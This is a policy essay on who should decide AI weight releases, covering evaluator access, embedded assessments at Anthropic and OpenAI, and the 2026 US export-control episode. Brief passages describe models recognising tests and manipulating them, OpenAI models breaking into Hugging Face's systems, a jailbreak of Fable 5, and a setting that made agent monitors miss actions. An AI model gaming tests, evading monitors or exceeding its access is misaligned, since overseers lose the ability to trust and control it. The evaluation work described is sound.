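Defenders of open weights accuse closed developers of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He made the same charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan. Bolt (2026) argues in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* that large developers want federal regulation that would limit open-source AI. Zuckerberg, contrary to the closed developers, argues in his August essay that "the most dangerous scenario" is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

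Closed developers have a commercial motive to oppose open models, because a cheap one can take customers from Claude or ChatGPT. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

But their conduct only partly fits the accusation. OpenAI joined the July 2026 letter defending open weights. It also opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support. Amodei's plan would apply first to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. Some people with no model to sell also want restrictions, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047.

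Sacks could answer that large companies often accept costly rules because smaller competitors can't afford them, and that a rule for today's leading laboratories may soon cover the open models that catch up with them. A law can therefore help incumbents even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the legal shops had to close. The bootleggers' support was not evidence about whether alcohol was harmful, but it was a good reason for legislators to check who gained from each clause. The same check is useful for AI bills. A rule that requires the same tests of hosted and open models is less suspect than one that only a hosted model can satisfy, although the fact that released weights can't be recalled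 can justify stricter treatment of open models where the danger is great enough.

### Remedies that leave the decision with the developer

Lawmakers could reduce the bias without taking the decision away from developers. The mildest remedy is to require a developer to disclose what it stands to gain from a release. This may not help much on its own. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

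Disclosing the tests in advance looks more promising. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials funded by an American public health institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After researchers began registering their main outcome before the trial, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, but registration makes it much harder to pick a favorable result afterwards. An AI developer could publish its tests, thresholds and comparison models before training ends, then publish the full results some weeks before releasing the weights.

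Recusal, in which people with a stake in a decision take no part in it, is hard to arrange at an AI company. Almost every senior employee owns shares, so a strict rule might leave nobody to decide. A company could still forbid anyone whose bonus depends on a launch from rating the model's risk. It could also bar the person who rates the risk from approving the release, which Meta's framework does not do.

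The best evidence supports outside evaluators the developer does not choose. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment.

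Congress adopted a weaker version of this idea after the 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers' employees can still do certification work for the FAA, but since 2022 the agency has had to approve each person a manufacturer selects.

AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigned an evaluator to each major release and published the findings before the developer released the weights. The developer could still release them after a bad report, but its directors, insurers and customers would know it had done so. If developers repeatedly ignored such reports, lawmakers would have much better grounds than suspicion about motives for taking the decision away from them. For the most dangerous models, though, lawmakers might not be able to wait for a pattern, because a single release could cause serious harm.

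## What outside reviewers know and lack

Moving release decisions outside the company reduces bias, but a reviewer with no stake in the release can still decide worse than a biased developer if the reviewer knows much less about the model. Whether the move improves decisions depends largely on what the reviewer gets to see.

### What the developer knows

The developer knows what it put in the training data, so it can tell whether the model was trained on detailed papers about dangerous viruses. It has unpublished test results. It usually also has a version of the model without refusal training, which gives a good idea of what an attacker could get from the weights. And it knows about its failures, such as an abandoned training run or an early version that cheated on its tests, which can point to weaknesses that ordinary tests of the finished model would miss.

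Published documents can mislead readers even when they are accurate. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The evaluation group METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone judging a weight release from public documents could be misled in the same way.

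Companies have also deliberately hidden information. Tobacco companies, for example, concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*).

The developer's knowledge has limits too. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Some outsiders know more than any developer about part of the problem. Anderljung and colleagues write that expertise in countering biological weapons may exist only in a few government bodies, so companies have difficulty hiring people who have it.

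### Levels of access

| Access | What reviewers can do | What they still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would | What it can do once someone has removed its safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further through the developer's service, then test it again | The effect of changes the service does not allow |
| Full weights | Alter the model in any way and study its internal calculations | What was in the training data and what earlier tests found |
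| Internal documents and staff | Check the developer's claims against its records and question the people who did the work | Anything the developer never tested or wrote down |

A reviewer can have the last kind of access without the others. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal document from the company.

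*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) found that most outside evaluators have tested models through a programming interface. That may be enough for a hosted model, which the public will use in much the same way, but it is not enough for open weights, because a reviewer who can only send queries is testing safeguards that an attacker will remove.

Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, while deliberate tampering gives a better idea of the upper limit. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Reviewers who can only query a model are therefore likely to be most wrong about the largest models.

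A reviewer of an open release needs at least fine-tuning access. Tse and colleagues call for full access to the weights, because people who download a model can also merge it with another, delete parts of it or edit it directly. They are probably right for the most dangerous models. A developer about to release the weights publicly has little reason to refuse them to a reviewer a month earlier, apart from the risk of an early leak.

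Attackers could steal model weights from outside reviewers who hold a copy, but this risk is manageable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Reviewers can avoid holding a copy by working on the developer's machines, but then the developer controls their access. Anderljung and colleagues warn that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power over any scrutinizing activity".

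### When a biased expert beats a neutral outsider

Economists have studied the choice between a biased expert and a less informed decision-maker for decades. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) analyzes when the decision-maker should let the expert decide.

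Their model fits weight releases reasonably well. Let *θ* be the right degree of openness for an AI model, from 0 (keep it private) to 1 (publish everything without restriction). Before anyone examines the AI model, every value of *θ* is equally likely. The developer knows *θ* but wants *b* more openness than is right. Society's loss is the square of the gap between the openness chosen and *θ*, so a mistake twice as large does four times the damage.

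If the developer decides, it chooses *θ* + *b* and the loss is *b*². (This ignores that the scale stops at 1.) An outsider who knows nothing about the model does best by choosing the middle, ½, and the average loss is then the variance of *θ*, which is 1/12. Handing the decision to this outsider therefore makes sense only if *b*² is greater than 1/12, which means the developer's bias has to exceed about 0.29, more than a quarter of the whole scale.

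The outsider could ask the developer for advice, but a developer that wants more openness will exaggerate, and the outsider knows it. Suppose *b* is 0.1. Crawford and Sobel's method shows that the developer can then credibly tell the outsider only whether *θ* is above or below 0.3. The outsider chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below, and loses about 0.031 on average, three times the 0.01 lost if the developer decides. Once *b* reaches 0.25, nothing the developer says is credible. Dessein shows that, in this version of the model, letting the developer decide is better than asking for its advice whenever that advice is worth anything.

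Access helps because the outsider no longer has to rely on what the developer says. Suppose the outsider can learn from testing whether *θ* is in the upper or lower half of the scale. That removes three quarters of the uncertainty, measured as variance, and cuts the average loss to 1/48 (about 0.021). The outsider now does better once *b* exceeds about 0.14.

| Developer's bias *b* | Loss if the developer decides | Loss if an outsider without access decides | Loss if an outsider with access decides | Best choice |
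|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.021 | The developer |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.021 | The outsider, but only with access |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.021 | The outsider, preferably with access |

Nobody has measured *b* for a real developer, so the model can't be used to settle who should decide. Still, it suggests that lawmakers should not give a body a veto without also giving it access. Someone who thinks developers are moderately biased could reasonably oppose a veto for a poorly informed regulator and support one for a well-informed one.

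### Where the model breaks down

In practice, weight release is nearly all-or-nothing, which strengthens the case for letting the developer decide. A slightly biased developer would always choose slightly wrong on a continuous scale, but if it can only publish or withhold, its bias changes the outcome only for borderline models.

The model also treats too much openness and too little as equally bad, which is wrong for dangerous AI models. Suppose half of all AI models are safe to publish, and wrongly withholding one does 1 unit of harm while wrongly publishing one does 10. An outsider who knows nothing and refuses everything wrongly withholds half the models, for an average harm of 0.5. A developer that publishes every safe model, but also wrongly publishes one of every 20 models it considers, does the same average harm (0.05 × 10). If the developer makes any more mistakes than that, refusing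 everything is better. If both kinds of mistake did 1 unit of harm, the developer's average would be only 0.05, compared with the outsider's 0.5.

Irreversibility also favours the outsider, since a refusal leaves time to learn more and release the weights later, while a developer's bias doesn't shrink with time. But together these two points could justify refusing almost anything, so their strength depends on how good the estimate of harm is. The outsider in the model is perfectly neutral, whereas officials lean towards refusal because they fear blame for a disaster.

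### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have gained a good deal of access since 2023, when METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, those tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect the launch.

By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That March, one METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR found that changing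 one setting made Anthropic's software misclassify its agents' actions, so the monitors would probably miss them. An outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to find this.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

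In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have blocked the review by Jurkovic and colleagues entirely, though it made no redactions.

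METR's first large report under wider access came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, with no payment from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which evidence was missing, so readers at least know how far they are relying on its judgement.

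METR was also willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose terms differ:

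| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
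| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | The first phase covers only that run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of deception and similar behaviour, for six weeks | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, likewise describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access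 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also narrowed Apollo's pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

None of these agreements is about publishing weights, and some of their terms would suit a weight release badly. If OpenAI planned to publish a finished model, the model would be internal-only until its release, so under Transluce's terms the public could learn nothing about it beforehand. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. For open weights, that works only if the developer holds the release until the assessors have published.

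Under Transluce's terms, the full, unredacted findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release but otherwise relies largely on management for information. This term would be worth copying, because access may achieve little without a link like this to the people who decide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

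### Government testers

Government institutes can combine technical staff with classified knowledge of weapons, which private evaluators can't easily do. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by December of that year it had tested over 30 advanced models. It probably has the strongest government testing team in the world, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and it has needed their agreement to see models before launch.

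The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of the Commerce Department, has had much less money. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, less than a sixth of the British budget. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that CAISI was about to get a new director. Several of the bills in Congress would put a new regulator in the same department, and that regulator would need far more staff than CAISI had then. The EU's evaluation unit, with 36 people, has a similar shortage of staff.

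Open weights do give government testers one advantage, because they can download and test a model without needing the developer's permission. CAISI did this with three DeepSeek models in 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But CAISI published these results about six weeks after the newest of the three models came out, so they could inform customers, and perhaps a decision about DeepSeek's next model, but not the release of the models it had tested.

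### Short tests, and models that recognise them

OpenAI evaluated GPT-4 for six months before launching it, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for the most capable models. Developers have since moved much faster. In 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that "higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort", meaning that patient users could get more out of the models than it had.

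Short review periods are a worse problem for open weights, because people who download them can keep working on them indefinitely. A reviewer with three weeks must predict what thousands of people will manage over several years with better methods. A six-month review would be too slow for this market, so the most practical way to get more time is to start before the model is finished, which requires evaluators who are already inside the company.

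Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that testing only the final version, shortly before launch, misses dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. This criticism matters less for a decision about weights, since the public will get the final version. But reviewers with early access would still learn how the developer trained the model and which problems it found along the way.

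Models can also spoil a test by recognising that they are being tested. Tse and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. Anderljung and colleagues compare the general problem to Volkswagen's cars, which met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.

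How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals will use the weights to attack hospitals, a reviewer can fine-tune the model to do its best at hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a model that was holding back will probably reveal more of its ability. If the danger is that the model will misbehave on its own, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence, and full access to the weights becomes more valuable because researchers can look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test.

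Better access won't help outside reviewers where the methods they need don't exist yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "auditing" companies' claims is therefore premature. Tests for hacking and biological dangers are more developed, so a reviewer with a veto would have better grounds for using it over those dangers than over loss of control.

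### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

The people best able to judge an advanced model have often helped to build one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, as did Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of the British institute. People also move from evaluators to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Hiring from developers gives evaluators knowledge they could hardly get otherwise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to embarrass it.

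Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal connections with the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if the staff it sends to Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors.

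The criticism about authority is correct, since METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The criticism about independence is harder to assess. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and publicly disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. But that disagreement didn't threaten a product, and nobody has seen how METR would behave if its findings could stop a major Anthropic launch.

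One remedy comes from American banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the job before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, but mainly to stop them from carrying secrets to a developer's competitors. To protect impartiality, the rule would also have to cover jobs at the developer they assessed. Qualified evaluators are scarce and AI companies pay very well, so a strict ban might lead people to skip evaluation work and go straight to the companies. Evaluation organizations could recruit more easily under such a rule if they paid departing staff for the year.

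## How the US government used its power over releases in 2026

A government that can examine a model thoroughly might still use its power over releases unfairly or carelessly. In the summer of 2026, the US government made one developer withdraw two models and persuaded another to restrict a launch. These cases provide some direct evidence of how officials use that power, but all the models involved were hosted, which limits what we can conclude about weight releases.

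### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

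The order does not authorise officials to require a licence, but they can still use other laws. The White House added that the order does not reduce agencies' existing powers or give anyone a right to sue. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic had just launched two versions of its newest model: Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, for general use. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either one. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it could not sort its users by nationality.

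On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

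As concessions, Anthropic promised to let the government test future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute started when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported finding a jailbreak that gave access to Fable's hacking abilities.

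*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI official. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account of the technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

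Anthropic's further tests supported its account. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that about half a dozen existing models could write the same code to demonstrate an attack. Kimi is Chinese, so blocking foreigners' access to Fable did little to deny them the ability to find these vulnerabilities.

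Anthropic seems to have been right about what Amazon demonstrated. Officials could still reasonably worry that a method that worked on easy tasks would work on harder ones with more effort, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats most of a model's safeguards. That worry was a reason to test Fable further, but hardly enough to justify cutting off hundreds of millions of people without a written explanation.

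The government got a safer model in one respect. Anthropic trained new filters that it said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them. The company also expected the filters to block harmless programming requests more often.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

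Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter applied to all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls such a broad requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

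The main legal dispute is over whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

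Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model by asking it enough questions, which is almost as good as getting the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes work out source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would be a stronger reason to block those answers than to block the whole model.

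A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have little left to decide. Such cases are also hard to win, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

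### A power without standards

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the letter plausible. He mainly objects that Commerce used a letter with no standards to settle contested technical facts while the company was already in a political fight with the government. He wants Congress to write "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

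The circumstances gave Anthropic reason to suspect unfair treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, publicly celebrated the letter. This does not prove that Commerce was retaliating, since officials had received a real report from a credible company. But without a published standard, neither side could show whether officials had treated Anthropic worse than its competitors.

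The government also showed signs of carelessness. Barring Anthropic's foreign staff might have kept some of the researchers who could fix the flaw from working on it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that BIS was blocking Fable while allowing sales of high-end AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

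Opponents of licensing can cite all this as a warning about what officials would do with more power. Supporters can reply that officials did it without a licensing law, and that a law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would have restrained them. The supporters have the stronger argument, but only if Congress also limits the use of export letters. Otherwise an official who couldn't justify refusing a licence could send an export letter instead.

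### How OpenAI launched GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted restrictions without any known order. CNBC reported in July that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same launch, without naming the developer. On 26 June the developer said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

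According to CNBC's sources, officials were by then deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. This denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, a little over two weeks earlier, that his department had worked to "approve" Fable.

A restricted launch can give network defenders time to prepare. But a court has even less to review when officials make a request than when they send an "is informed" letter. Officials could also quietly ask a developer not to publish open weights, and the public might never learn about the request or the reason for it.

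### The August framework

The administration completed the voluntary review framework in early August and previewed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish the text. Axios, citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

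The White House guidelines exempted US open-weight models from government review. Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the framework would probably affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues had already warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026).

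The secrecy made it harder to judge whether officials were treating companies equally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the developers most affected by the exemption could not read its terms. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify its tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

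### What export controls can do about weights

The shutdown worked because Anthropic had the only copies of its models, which would not have been so if it had published the weights. If the government made a mistake, it was also easy to reverse, since Anthropic could turn the models back on.

In one way, though, export law fits weights better than it fits hosted access. A developer that sends weights to a foreigner hands over the technology itself, so there is much less doubt that it has exported something.

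The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, on the export control list. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. But the rule exempted published weights, so it could not have stopped an open release. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, saying the rule "stifled American innovation". That left Commerce without a standing control on weights, and its letter to Anthropic a year later applied only to that company.

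| Stage | What US export law can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights private | Sending them abroad or giving them to foreign staff; possibly foreigners' use of the hosted model | The dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export |
| The developer is about to publish | Possibly the first publication, if Commerce sends a letter in time | Published material is generally exempt |
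| The weights are public | Sales of chips and dealings with particular companies | Existing copies keep working |

No one has tested whether Commerce could forbid a first publication. It could argue that weights are still controlled technology until the developer posts them. The developer would answer that export rules exempt published material, and would probably add a free speech claim. Commerce could change its rules to remove the exemption for dangerous models. It did something similar in 2020, when its rules began covering certain files for 3D-printing firearms even when someone posts them online.

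A general rule would be fairer than another private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the abilities it is worried about and place models that have them in a temporary export control category. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. But an export licence that allowed publication only if foreigners could not get the weights would amount to a ban. Just Security notes that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access and do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

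Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, if they target the right chokepoints. For example, large models need expensive chips, so restricting chip sales can make it harder for a foreign organisation to run many copies, though it would not stop a small group that needed only one.

Officials have also considered measures against Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an order that would make American companies that host these models liable for security breaches, and use of the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign companies. These measures could keep Chinese models out of American businesses.

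### Why the government exempted open models

The government thus planned to review only the models it could later switch off. The framework reportedly also says it doesn't restrict open models after release, but officials gave up little by agreeing to that, since they couldn't switch those models off anyway.

The White House had not publicly explained the exemption when Tech Brew wrote about it in August. Reports based on unnamed officials and other sources suggest several reasons.

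The most straightforward reason for exempting open models is that they were less capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) noted that they did not yet match the best American closed models. That was a fair reason to give them low priority in August, but it would not stay true for long. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 appeared in June, and open models lag by about four months on average, so they would reach the same level around October.

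A second reason for the exemption was competition with China. Trump's July 2025 policy plan called for developers to make open models freely available worldwide, as Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reported. A voluntary American review would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba, so it could delay American open models by a month while Chinese rivals released theirs without waiting. This is the best argument for the exemption, though like the argument from marginal risk, it is weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

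MacCarthy attributes the result partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also helping to free open models from safety review. According to Mitchell, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary the week before the preview. The timing doesn't show that he asked for the exemption.

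The administration soon began reconsidering the exemption for open models. On 12 August WIRED reported that officials would almost certainly extend the framework to open models that reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), officials feared that if only closed models could get the government's endorsement, businesses would avoid open ones, which would discourage American companies from making them. They also feared that up to 30 days of testing would hold back development. Keeping the exemption, which was meant to help open models, could therefore hurt them, but so could ending it. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) names banks and retailers among the businesses drawn to open models, and such customers might well value a government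 test.

The change was due within months, but on 13 October Conner still listed which models the framework covered as a question the government had not answered. Two days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Without the text of the framework, outsiders could not tell whether the government was supposed to have reviewed the release first.

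## Genetically modified organisms as a precedent for release approval

No government has yet run a licensing system for model weights, so evidence on how one might work has to come from other irreversible releases. One example is the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which are plants, animals and microbes whose genes scientists have altered. GMOs can reproduce and spread once released. The European Union and the United States have both reviewed these releases in advance for more than 30 years, with very different results despite looking at much the same science.

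### How the EU decides

The main EU law is Directive 2001/18/EC. A company that wants to run a field trial needs permission only from the country where the trial takes place. Selling a GMO throughout the EU takes more steps:

1. The company sends one country's national authority a dossier containing its studies, an assessment of the environmental risks and a monitoring plan.
2. The authority writes its own assessment. Other member states can comment or object, and so can the public.
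3. If a country maintains an objection, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks, gives an opinion.
4. The European Commission drafts a decision, and a committee of national officials votes on it.
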